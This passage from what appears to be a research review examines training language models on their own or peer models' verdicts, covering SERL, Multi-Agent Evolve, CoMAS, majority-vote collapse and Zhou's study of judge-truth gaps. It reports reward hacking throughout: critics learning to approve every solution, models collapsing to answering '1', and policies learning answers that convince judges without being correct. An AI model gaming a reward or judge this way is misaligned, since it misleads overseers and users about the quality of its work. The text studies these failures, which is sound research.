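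SERL also tries to stop answers from winning just by being longer. A win counts only if the winner is between 80% and 120% as long as the loser, and it counts for less the longer the winner is. For example, a winner that is 10% longer than the loser gets 1/1.1, or about 0.91, of a win. Summaries stayed around 600 tokens with this rule, but grew to more than 1,000 within a few iterations without it.

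On AlpacaEval, SERL raised Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the judge's consistency reward, it reached only 54.5%. It reached 54.0% when the order of the answers wasn't swapped, because the judge came to prefer whichever answer appeared second. Training the model only as a judge lowered the win rate slightly, to 51.5%. So the consistency reward seems to help, perhaps by making the answers' rewards less noisy, but not by itself.

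These results all come from other language models' preferences, and SERL has no hidden check against ground truth. The judge's average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6, which Ou and colleagues interpret as 80% accuracy in terms of consistency. If ties are rare, 0.6 does mean that about 80% of judgments agree with the ranking, but the same judge produced the ranking.

In one published example, the evaluating model judged SERL's summary of a football report accurate despite two errors. The summary mentions a need for "summer transfers", while the report says only that there is work to do in the summer. It also presents the home fans' chant of "Boring Boring Chelsea" as a response to their own team's moments of flair, although the fans were mocking the visitors' defending. The evaluating model even listed the transfers among the summary's strengths.

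### Questions, answers and verdicts from one model

In Multi-Agent Evolve, the small Qwen model that Chen and colleagues trained also generates its own questions. It writes them as the proposer, answers them as the solver, and grades both questions and answers as the judge. Let $Q$ be the judge's grade for the question, $V$ its grade for an answer and $\bar{V}$ its average grade for five answers to the question, all on a scale up to 1. Let $F$ be a format score, which is 1 if the output contains exactly one correct pair of tags, 0.5 if it contains several and 0 otherwise. The rewards are

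$$R_{\text{proposer}} = \frac{Q + (1 - \bar{V}) + F}{3}, \qquad R_{\text{solver}} = \frac{V + F}{2}, \qquad R_{\text{judge}} = F$$

On the judge's original ten-point scale, an answer with any factual or logical error scores at most 3, one with an omission scores at most 7, and only correct, complete and concise answers can score 8 or more. The judge grades questions on a similar scale, giving the lowest grades to those that are unsolvable, contradictory or too open-ended. The solver's practice pool includes only questions with $Q$ of at least 0.7.

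This filter is needed because the proposer earns more when the solver does badly. For a correctly formatted question that is clear and hard, with $Q = 0.9$ and $\bar{V} = 0.5$, the proposer earns 0.80. If the question is clear but easy, with the same $Q$ and $\bar{V} = 0.9$, the proposer earns 0.67. If it is impossible, with $Q = 0.2$ and $\bar{V} = 0.1$, the proposer earns 0.70, which is more than for the easy question. The filter keeps the impossible question out of the pool, but the proposer still gets the reward for writing it.

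The filter also depends on the judge's accuracy. Chen and colleagues show a question that the judge graded highly, which asks for the best solution to gargle with for a sore throat. Two of its four options are similar mixtures of salt, water and baking soda, and nothing in the question clearly makes one better than the other.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 22 benchmarks. On all but the coding benchmarks, a separate 70-billion-parameter model compared each final answer with the known correct answer, so these scores did depend on ground truth.

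| Version | Overall average |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.33 |
| Trained from 16 questions that the model itself had written | 58.51 |
| Trained with 967 reference questions, without their answers | 59.87 |
| The same, without training the judge | 57.24 |
| The same, without training the solver | 57.79 |
| The same, without training the proposer | 57.90 |
| The same, without the question filter | 56.15 |
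| The same, without format rewards | 59.44 |

In the version that scored 59.87, the proposer wrote about half of its questions from scratch and half as harder variations on existing ones. Imitating the correct answers to the 967 reference questions lowered the average to 53.87, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the small and very mixed dataset. They report that their models kept improving for more than 250 steps, whereas the gains reported for R-Zero, an earlier self-play system, covered only 45 steps of solver training.

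The filter mattered most. Without it, performance fell by about one point on the benchmarks related to the reference questions but by more than eight on the others, as bad questions entered the pool and the proposer based new questions on them.

The effect of training the judge is harder to explain. Like the CoMAS scorer, the judge earns reward only for format, which cannot directly teach it to judge accurately. Yet leaving out its training lowered performance by 2.6 points, and Chen and colleagues conclude that every role needs training. One possible reason is that readable scores matter early on, because the program uses a neutral score when it cannot extract one. But removing the format rewards lowered performance by only 0.4 points, and if the judge's format reward was among those removed, the judge had no reward at all. The two results are hard to reconcile unless some of the 2.6 points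 is chance variation between runs.

The run without solver training still finished about 2.5 points above the untrained model. The roles share weights, so training the model to write questions and format verdicts can also change how it answers. Some of the gain may therefore have little to do with the judge's assessment of the answers.

Multi-Agent Evolve is meant for general tasks, but Chen and colleagues prompt its proposer to avoid subjective writing, and their rubric gives low grades to very open-ended questions. They had found that when the proposer drifted towards open-ended writing questions, it made the model worse on most benchmarks. The system thus works best on questions whose answer keys are easiest to write.

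### What each kind of verdict makes easy to exploit

Absolute scores encourage an agent to add whatever the scale or the judge happens to reward, such as verbosity in the Panel of Peers rubric. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured such biases in five high-quality reward models and found that those related to length, flattery and overconfidence persist despite earlier efforts to remove them. Absolute scores can also all rise if the judge becomes lenient. However, they let a trainer set a minimum standard, as Panel of Peers and Multi-Agent Evolve do. A trainer can't do this with a count of wins, because even among four bad answers some will win more often than others.

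Pairwise verdicts are more sensitive to style than separate scores are. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers, found which one a judge preferred, and rewrote the other to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched its preference about 35% of the time when it compared the two directly, but only 9% of the time when it scored them separately. Separate scoring is more robust partly because it is less sensitive to differences in general, whereas a judge that has to find a difference may choose by tone. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the four judges in the study gave them identical separate scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

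Training image generators gave the opposite result. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often gave similar images nearly identical scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turned these tiny differences into large advantages. The generators drifted towards oversaturated or unnaturally dark pictures while their scores kept rising. Replacing the scores with win rates greatly reduced this problem.

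The two findings are compatible if the problem with the image scores was mostly noise. Suppose four equally good answers score 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, and the first is ahead only because it sounds more confident. GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If a pairwise judge also prefers the confident answer, that answer wins all its comparisons and the others split theirs evenly, which gives win rates of 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. After normalisation the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. Win rates can average out random errors, but not a consistent preference. If a judge consistently prefers confident prose, direct comparison may even be worse than separate scoring, since Tripathi and colleagues' separate scores often did not reflect the difference at all.

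Critique-based scores give the judge specific objections to check, but they also give agents another text they can use to persuade it, as in CoMAS. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a critique can reach the right verdict through faulty steps, so rewarding the verdict also reinforces bad reasoning. It proposes having the model revise its answer several times using the critique and counting the correct revisions, which requires an answer key.

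Rewarding critics for the solver's later success can make them too cautious. In *Critique-RL* (2025), critics trained this way on school mathematics problems encouraged the solver to leave its answers unchanged. The CoMAS reward, by contrast, pushes critics to object too much.

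## How does training collapse when agents' own verdicts are the only signal?

To see what critics and scorers each contribute to CoMAS, Xue and colleagues trained one version without critics and another without scorers. In both versions, the average reward started at about 0.8 rather than 0.5. It then fell without critics and rose towards 1.0 without scorers. After training, both versions did slightly worse on benchmarks than the untrained model.

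### Scores without critiques

In the version without critics, an agent reads the question and the solution and immediately gives a score. A high score lowers no agent's reward, because there is no critic to lose what the solver gains.

Xue and colleagues print one example of what went wrong. In the question, 0.770 moles of carbon monoxide and 0.770 moles of steam react in a 50-litre container until they reach equilibrium, with an equilibrium constant of 0.534. The task is to find the amount of hydrogen, $x$. The volume cancels out, which leaves

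$$\frac{x}{0.770 - x} = \sqrt{0.534}$$

and so $x$ is about 0.325 moles. The solver sets up this equation correctly but slips at the end and answers 0.323, which is less than 1% off. The scorer gives it a 1, the lowest score. It objects that the solution treats $0.770 - x$ as if it were 0.770, which the solution never does, and that it neglects the volume, which makes no difference. A strict answer key might also reject 0.323, but not for those reasons.

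Stricter scoring could have made the rewards more accurate, since an average reward of 0.8 was probably much too generous. The full system, which starts from the same model, got only about 38% of validation answers right at the start of training. But if scores fall for right and wrong solutions alike, solvers learn nothing from them. Xue and colleagues published a comparison of rewards with ground truth only for the full system, so it is unclear how much this happened.

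They call the fall in rewards unexpected and do not establish its cause. If scorers still earned reward only for a readable format, as in the full system, harsh scoring earned them no extra reward. Worse solutions could explain part of the fall, but the agents lost less than a point on benchmarks. Their scoring could also have drifted, because nothing holds an agent to its original standards. The scores began near the top of the scale, so drift could lower them further than it could raise them. A run with a frozen scorer would help separate these explanations.

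### Critics who are paid to agree

In the version without scorers, each critic ends its comments by declaring the solution correct or incorrect. The solver's reward is the share of critics who approve, and the critics' rewards depend on how well they agree. Xue and colleagues do not give the exact formula for agreement. In the simplest case, two critics each earn 1 if their verdicts match and 0 otherwise, which gives the following payoffs.

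| First critic | Second critic | Solver's reward | Each critic's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Correct | Incorrect | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The agents' best joint strategy is to call every solution correct. Critics would do equally well by rejecting every solution, but every agent is also a solver, and solvers would then earn no reward.

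The algorithm trains each text only on its own reward, so a critique gets no reward for the solver's success. Critics moved towards approval because they were already approving most solutions at the start, as the initial average reward of 0.8 shows. If the other critic approves 85% of solutions, for example, approving earns 0.85 on average and rejecting earns 0.15. Approval therefore earned more reward from the first step, and its advantage grew as more critics adopted it.

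Critics rewarded for agreeing with each other get less reward for judging honestly than for approving everything, unless they are nearly perfect. Two critics who are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently agree on 58% of solutions (both right on 49%, both wrong on 9%). Each would get an average reward of 0.58, while two critics who approve everything would each get 1.

The printed example shows how little the solution comes to matter. The question asks for the Hall voltage, the small sideways voltage that appears when a current flows through a metal strip in a magnetic field. For a copper strip 150 micrometres thick, carrying 34 amperes in a field of 0.95 tesla, the answer is

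$$V = \frac{iB}{net} = \frac{34 \times 0.95}{(8.47\times10^{28})(1.602\times10^{-19})(1.5\times10^{-4})} \approx 1.6\times10^{-5}\ \text{volts}$$

or about 16 microvolts, where $i$ is the current, $B$ the field, $n$ the density of electrons, $e$ the charge of one electron and $t$ the thickness. The solver uses neither the current nor the thickness. Its formula multiplies the field by the electron density and then divides by the electron density, so it returns the field strength, 0.95, as a voltage. This is about 60,000 times too large. Both critics approve. The second one announces a calculation error, repeats the same calculation, gets 0.95 again and declares the solution correct.

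### What the broken rewards cost

The rewards degraded much more than the agents did. The table shows the average change from the untrained model across seven benchmarks, in percentage points. In the right-hand column, the model answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as its final answer.

| Version | Answering once | Most common of several answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoMAS, four agents | +1.50 | +2.02 |
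| Full CoMAS, two agents | +0.32 | +0.86 |
| Without critics | −0.78 | −0.70 |
| Without scorers | −0.04 | −0.27 |

Xue and colleagues state that they used two agents for these tests, but the row for full CoMAS in their results table repeats the four-agent figures. If the cut-down versions did have two agents, they should be compared with two-agent CoMAS, and the benefit of the full design shrinks. When agents answer once, its advantage over the version without scorers falls from 1.54 points to 0.36, and its advantage over the version without critics from 2.28 to 1.10.

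One of these results also depends on a single benchmark. The agents trained without critics lost 5.49 points on HumanEval, or nine of its 164 programming tasks. On the other six benchmarks, their average change when answering once was zero. Repeated evaluations of the same model on HumanEval typically varied by one or two points, so the loss is probably real for those agents. But Xue and colleagues report only one training run for each version, and another run might have turned out differently.

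In the version without scorers, the agents gamed the reward completely but still answered about as well as before. The reward probably did little harm because once every solution and every critique earns 1, all the advantages are zero and the weights stop changing. Training was also short, and longer experiments with other rewards have done far more damage.

### Gaming a judge that never changes

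The CoMAS agents judged while they were learning, so their standards could shift. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, removed that possibility by training Qwen 2.5 7B on the verdicts of a frozen copy of itself. The judge saw the question and the solver's final answer, but was not given the correct answer, and replied only "correct" or "incorrect". To make manipulation harder, they hid everything the solver wrote outside its answer tags from the judge.

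The first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, the solver can make 19 with (7 × 3) − 2. Finding such an expression takes search, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic, so the task is well suited to a judge. Simonds and colleagues tried four judging prompts, from a simple request to very explicit instructions, and used a program as a hidden check.

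Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every prompt. Under the three less explicit prompts, the solver then found kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepted, and its reward rose above its true performance, which ended up poor. Under the most explicit prompt, reward tracked true performance, and the solver improved by about 20%, as much as a solver trained on the program's verdicts.

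The judge stayed the same throughout training, so its weak spots were there from the start, and training led the solver to them. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers, measured before training, can therefore be far lower than its error rate on the answers that training will produce.

Simonds and colleagues developed the explicit prompt through repeated revisions to reduce the number of wrong answers that the judge accepted, and counting those requires knowing which answers are wrong. So although ground truth never entered the reward, it helped them choose the judge. For a task with no checker, it would be much harder to tell the one reliable prompt from the three unreliable ones.

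A second task, finding integrals, shows that a judge can be useful without being very accurate. On a set of fairly simple integrals, the judge wrongly accepted about 10% of wrong answers and wrongly rejected about 10% of correct ones, and the solver still improved. But the false-positive rate slowly rose, mainly because the judge had fewer wrong answers to reject. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong and the judge accepts 5 of them, a false-positive rate of 10%. If the solver then stops making 25 of the mistakes that the judge catches, the judge still accepts the same 5, and the rate is 20%. The judge is no worse than before, but it misses a larger share of the errors that remain. Some of the apparent errors in the experiment were also correct answers in a format that the checking program could not read.

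In the most self-contained test, the model generated 9,000 practice integrals, solved them and trained on the frozen copy's verdicts. It reached 43% on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Simonds and colleagues report this as an 8% improvement. The model then stopped improving, probably because the frozen copy was no longer a good enough judge for it to learn more.

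### Majority votes: one answer to every question

Most of the evidence about long training runs comes from rewards based on majority votes or the model's confidence. Unlike these rewards, a judge reads the answer and may spot an error in it. The failures of vote and confidence rewards therefore suggest that training on a judge's scores could also fail, but they do not test this directly.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes. At each step, the model answered 16 questions 32 times each. On two sets of competition problems, it improved about as much as a copy trained with the answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, its accuracy kept pace at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps at roughly three quarters of the level eventually reached with the answer key, and then collapsed.

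After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every question with a few meaningless fragments and the boxed answer 1. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage—" followed by 1, but the correct answer is 8. This policy is optimal for the reward because all 32 samples match, whatever the question is. A small KL penalty (weight 0.001) did not prevent the collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

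He et al. prove that majority-vote training on a single question ends with the model always giving whichever answer was most common at the start. The proof assumes that every update makes the majority answer more likely and that the majority answer never changes. Under their formula, with $\beta = 1$, repeated rounds raise that answer's probability from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates make only part of this change each round.

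The model that answered 1 to everything violated the second assumption, because 1 cannot have been the most common first answer to most of those questions. The proof treats each question separately, but the same weights answer all of them. A habit learned on some questions can therefore spread to others, and one that works on every question earns more reward than thousands of separate answers.

This may also explain why small datasets are safer. When the researchers trained the same 7B model on only the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, it settled on one answer per problem, and its accuracy stayed high. Once all the samples for a problem agree, there is nothing left to reward or punish, so training stops. With a large dataset, the model keeps getting new questions on which its samples disagree, so training keeps rewarding any shortcut that produces agreement.

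Damage from this kind of training can also go unnoticed in ordinary tests. As a comparison for CoMAS, Xue and colleagues trained agents with majority votes on mathematics questions. These agents improved by 0.84 points on average when they answered alone and by 1.22 points when they debated. In AutoGen, another set-up where agents solve problems by conversation, their score fell by 5.98 points. The votes may not fully explain this drop, because the agents received dummy rewards on programming and science questions, where voting did not work.

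### Gains that rise and then fall

To test whether better settings could prevent collapse, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with majority votes and with four confidence rewards. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per question. Early on, majority-vote training matched or beat training with the answer key on three competition benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Some settings delayed the fall considerably, but nearly all eventually led to collapse. With the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

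Training can raise accuracy at first when a model's most common answer is right more often than a single sampled answer. Suppose the most common answer is right on 60% of questions and a single sampled answer is right 45% of the time. Training the model to always give its most common answer raises its accuracy to 60%. Accuracy cannot go higher unless the most common answer changes from wrong to right on some questions. The early rise thus mostly comes from drawing out what the model could already do.

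Even wrong rewards can have this effect. He and colleagues took six problems on which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong and trained the model on each one separately. The model became more confident in its mistakes on those problems, yet it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Training had made the model more decisive in general, and it favoured the correct answer on the other two problems. Early improvement on benchmarks, including the small gains from CoMAS, is therefore weak evidence that a reward is accurate.

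CoMAS trained on only 2,000 questions, which is weak evidence about whether it would eventually decline. In the run that ended with the model answering 1 to everything, the model peaked after between 6,400 and 9,600 questions, though the two systems differ too much for a direct comparison.

He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable for intrinsic rewards, but they use the term more narrowly than usual, to mean rewards based on votes and confidence. Their analysis leaves out general systems such as Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model. They put the Countdown experiments in a different category because checking an answer there is much easier than finding one. In their own preliminary test of self-verification, which relies on the same asymmetry, the model kept improving without this kind of collapse. It is still an open question what happens over long runs when a judge grades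 work that is as hard to check as to produce.

### Separating the reward from the current policy

*Co-rewarding* traces the collapse to two features of these rewards. The model being trained also produces the labels, so any shift in its answers shifts the labels in the same direction. The labels also come from a single view of each question, so a shortcut needs to work only on that view to earn reward.

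The first remedy adds a second view. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites every question in different words. The model in training answers both versions, and the majority answer to one version serves as the label for the other. The second remedy takes the labels from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly. After each step $k$, the teacher's weights become

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha_k\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

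with $\alpha_k$ rising from 0.99 towards 0.9999. The teacher follows the student by about 1% per step at first and hardly at all by the end. A third version combines both remedies.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. MATH500 and AMC consist of competition problems, and GSM8K consists of school word problems.

| Source of the labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
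|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 71.2% | 26.2% | 21.1% |
| Answer key | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% |
| Vote on the reworded question | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Slow teacher's vote | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% |
| Slow teacher's vote on the reworded question | 79.2% | 90.5% | 49.0% |

The GSM8K column probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. A model that solves 71% of competition problems but only 26% of easier ones is probably losing marks for the format of its answers, which training can correct quickly. On the two harder benchmarks, the slow teacher recovers much, but not all, of the difference between majority votes and the answer key.

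The reworded questions alone kept training stable on one set of problems, but the model still collapsed on DAPO. A model that answers 1 to every question also answers 1 to every reworded question, so rewording helps only against shortcuts that depend on the wording. Training with the slow teacher remained stable on both sets. The teacher's labels became more accurate as training went on, while the accuracy of ordinary majority votes rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero.

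Freezing the labels is simpler. In the self-training experiments on DAPO, the researchers collected the untrained model's majority answers once and used them throughout. Training became stable and reached about the same performance as the changing votes had at their best. But frozen labels never improve. When *Co-rewarding* stopped updating the teacher, the accuracy of the teacher's labels stayed flat, and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 88.4% on GSM8K after training on DAPO, compared with 94.0% when the teacher was slowly updated.

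A slow teacher is a compromise between these two risks, and it may be stable partly because training ends before it has fully followed the student. After 300 steps on the published schedule, the original model still contributes a little under a quarter of the teacher's weights. If the student drifted for long enough, the teacher would eventually follow.

Two other precautions worked in the self-training experiments. One was to train only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems, which the researchers could identify without an answer key by choosing those where the samples agreed most. The model did about as well as one trained with the answer key on the full set, and it did not collapse within three passes. Its reward was soon close to 0.9, so it had little left to gain from a shortcut. The other was to hold out 1% of the problems, about 170, and stop training when performance on them peaked.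 This adds little work, but it requires some questions with known answers.

### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a more optimistic account. It asks why self-rewarding models improve steadily when one might expect them to collapse, and proves that repeated rounds can overcome a poor start. Let $y_T^*$ be the answer that the model considers most likely after $T$ rounds. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of questions on which the model gives that answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

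$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{\left(1+\sqrt{nc}\right)^{(T-1)/2}}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples per round, and $\kappa_0$ is the average of 1 divided by the probability that the starting model gives its most likely answer. $\kappa_0$ is large when that model spreads its probability over many answers. $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer on any question in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its two most likely answers. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the effect of a large $\kappa_0$ soon disappears. The other term shrinks only as $n$ grows.

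The proof rests on several assumptions. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, so it measures the model's confidence and is not a judge's score. Each round fits the model to these rewards with a variant of DPO, using the current model as the reference copy and a regularisation weight $\beta$ of at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The model must be able to represent the ideal policy, and both $c$ and $\gamma$ must be above zero.

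None of the experiments described here satisfies all of these conditions.

| Experiment | Main departures from the theorem |
|---|---|
| CoMAS without critics or without scorers (Xue and colleagues) | The reward is a score or a measure of agreement, and no KL penalty ties the agents to a reference copy |
| Countdown and integrals (Simonds and colleagues) | A frozen judge sets the reward, so the reward does not change with the policy |
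| Majority votes (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*) | The reward depends only on whether final answers match |
| Confidence rewards (He and colleagues) | The reward is close to the one in the theorem, but the training algorithm is different and answers can change length |

The confidence rewards come closest, but three of the four failed in ways the theorem doesn't cover, because it assumes that all answers have the same fixed length. In He and colleagues' experiments, one of the three made answers shorter and shorter, and the other two led the model to pad them with repetition.

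Even when the conditions hold, the bound may be too loose to be useful for a language model. If the model's most likely answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.000035. With that value for $c$, and with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the first term alone stays above 1 until $n$ exceeds 11 million samples per round. Until then the bound is uninformative, because it limits a share of questions, which can't exceed 1 anyway. Yuan and colleagues used fewer than 7,000 preference pairs in each of their rounds.

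The more basic limitation is that the theorem defines success without reference to correct answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* describes its result as a safeguard against model collapse, but the bound concerns only how much probability the model puts on the answer it ranks highest. A model that answers 1 to every question with certainty has a failure rate of zero by this definition. The theorem describes how a model becomes confident and consistent. This is compatible with the collapses seen in experiments, where the model that wrote "espionage—" had also become very consistent.

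## How do agents learn to convince a judge instead of being right?

Anyone reading the answers of the model that wrote "espionage—" could see that it had broken down. A model can also learn to write tidy, plausible answers that are wrong but that a judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou measured this effect in models that train on their own verdicts, using a hidden check to record which answers were correct.

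### Zhou's self-play experiment

The main experiment uses a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and school math problems from GSM8K. Training has two rounds with the same steps.

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model, now prompted as a strict grader, reads the question and one answer, without the correct answer, and gives a score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
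3. Where a question has both accepted and rejected answers, the trainer makes a preference pair with an accepted answer as the better one.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

For the hidden check, a program compares the model's final answers to 1,319 separate test questions with the answer key.

Zhou ran the experiment with three random seeds. On average, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The gap between the two grew from just over 50 percentage points to about 74.

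A control run kept the training method but replaced the judge's verdict with an exact match against the answer key. The pass rate did not inflate, so the judge's reward, not DPO itself, had taught the model to get more wrong answers accepted. Accuracy hardly changed in the control either, so the judge's reward doesn't explain the flat accuracy. Two short rounds were apparently too little to teach the model more mathematics, whatever the reward.

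Larger models also had this problem when they judged themselves. The next table gives averages over three seeds on a smaller set of 128 test questions, which is slightly easier for the 4B model than the full set.

| Model size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass rate after | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 |
| 4B | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 |
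| 8B | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 |
| 14B | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 |

### What a pass rate is made of

Let $a$ be the accuracy, $F$ the judge's false-positive rate, and $T$ its true-positive rate, the share of correct answers that it accepts. The accepted answers are the correct ones it accepts plus the wrong ones it accepts, so the pass rate is

$$P = aT + (1-a)F$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the judge–truth gap:

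$$P - a = (1-a)F - a(1-T)$$

The first term on the right counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. $F$ can't exceed 1 and the second term can't be negative, so

$$P - a \le 1 - a$$

Zhou's figures after training show how close a judge can come to this limit. Accuracy was about 0.20, the false-positive rate 0.906 and the true-positive rate about 0.965. Out of 1,000 answers, then, 200 are correct and the judge accepts 193 of them. It also accepts about 725 of the 800 wrong ones. The pass rate is about 92%, and nearly four in five accepted answers are wrong. The gap is about 72 points, out of a possible 80. (The three-seed average of 93.8% is slightly more than these rates allow, so the two sets of figures probably come from different samples.)

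The judge was already poor at rejecting wrong answers before training. It initially passed 71.6% of answers, so even if it accepted every correct one, it must also have accepted about 64% of the wrong ones.

The bound follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any judge, human or machine. It shows where a large gap is possible. If a model gets 95% of its answers right, the gap can't exceed 5 points, but at 20% accuracy it can reach 80. A small gap doesn't show that the judge is any good, however. When the model is 95% accurate, a judge that accepts everything has a gap of only 5 points, even though its verdicts contain no information. Calculating the bound also requires knowing the model's accuracy, which takes ground truth.

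### Why training favours convincing mistakes

According to Zhou, a judge that reads a finished answer scores how plausible it looks. The grading prompt told the judge to solve the problem independently, but the judge's reply was limited to 256 tokens and had to give the score before the explanation. The judge therefore probably settled on a score before writing any reasoning.

The preference pairs then trained the model to produce answers that the judge accepted, whether or not they were correct. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, at most 28% of the accepted answers in the first round were correct (0.20 divided by 0.716), so most of the answers that could serve as the better half of a pair were wrong. For at least 41% of the questions, all four answers would have been wrong ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$, and more if some questions are much harder than others). A pair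 from such a question can only teach the model the difference between a mistake that the judge accepts and one that it rejects.

Correct answers were still more likely to be accepted than wrong ones, so the pairs also favoured accuracy to some extent, but the model may have been unable to learn from this. In the control, even perfect feedback did not seem to make it better at these problems quickly, whereas it could evidently learn to sound right within two rounds. The model does not need a concept of a judge or an aim to deceive one for this to happen, because DPO raises the probability of whatever the accepted answers have in common.

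Models can also learn to convince human graders instead of being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested models after ordinary training on human preferences. Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers was 24.1% higher for the trained models on questions about long texts and 18.3% higher on programming tasks, although the training had not made the models better at either.

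### A second model family, with mixed results

Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge, using five seeds and 256 test questions. Zhou also had an untrained Qwen3-4B grade the answers from three of the runs, to find out whether the answers had changed or only the judge.

| Seed | Pass rate before → after | Accuracy before → after | Qwen judge's false-positive rate before → after |
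|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2% → 81.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 61.7% |
| 1 | 65.6% → 86.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 63.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% → 59.8% | 24.2% → 23.0% | 34.5% → 31.0% |
| 3 | 65.2% → 81.6% | 24.2% → 25.4% | – |
| 4 | 65.2% → 64.1% | 24.2% → 24.2% | – |

The pass rate rose sharply in three of the five runs. In the other two it fell slightly, and Gemma's false-positive rate did not rise. So the same settings can lead to gaming in one run and not in another, and a single run without gaming is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

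The last column is more informative because the Qwen judge took no part in the training. It still accepted far more of the wrong answers from the two gamed runs, and slightly fewer from the clean one. A judge becoming more lenient towards its own work would not explain this pattern. The answers themselves had become more convincing to other models too, which is why panels of judges gave Zhou limited protection.

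### How much depends on Zhou's set-up

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by switching off the model's usual reasoning and requiring it to return only a final answer and a short trace in a fixed format. The same Qwen3-4B model solves about 93% of these problems when it reasons first. The main experiment therefore shows what happens to a model that has been artificially made wrong most of the time.

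With normal reasoning, the gap was much smaller, about 9 to 13 points. This fits the bound, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives a judge fewer mistakes to accept. This failure is probably a small risk for someone training a capable model on easy mathematics.

But people want judges for difficult tasks, where accuracy is low even without any interference, and judges overrate plausible answers outside school mathematics too. Zhou also found this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B, with its normal reasoning, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and judged them itself, while hidden unit tests checked which ones worked. Zhou didn't train the model, but selected the program the judge scored highest from a growing number of candidates, which is a simple way to put pressure on a judge. With one candidate,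 the judge–truth gap was 20 points. With 16, it was almost 59, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. In competition mathematics, a different model that judged its own answers reached a gap of about 35 points with 16 candidates, although nearly a third of its final answers were unreadable.

The evidence is also limited because most of Zhou's training runs used self-judging. A separate judge did not remove the problem, since a Qwen policy trained on a Llama judge's verdicts still ended up with a gap of about 40 points, averaged over three seeds. But Zhou did not train a group of agents on each other's verdicts, so any conclusion about such groups is an inference. That inference seems fair for agents that start as copies of one model, since they are likely to find the same mistakes plausible. In CoMAS, however, the scorer also reads a critique,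 which may point out the mistake in a wrong answer. Zhou treats debate as a separate mechanism and does not test it.

### Separate judges and ordinary solutions

A follow-up, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), studies separate judges in more detail and lets the policies write ordinary worked solutions. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters to solve GSM8K problems, using rewards from judges that never changed. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and were used in 12 combinations.

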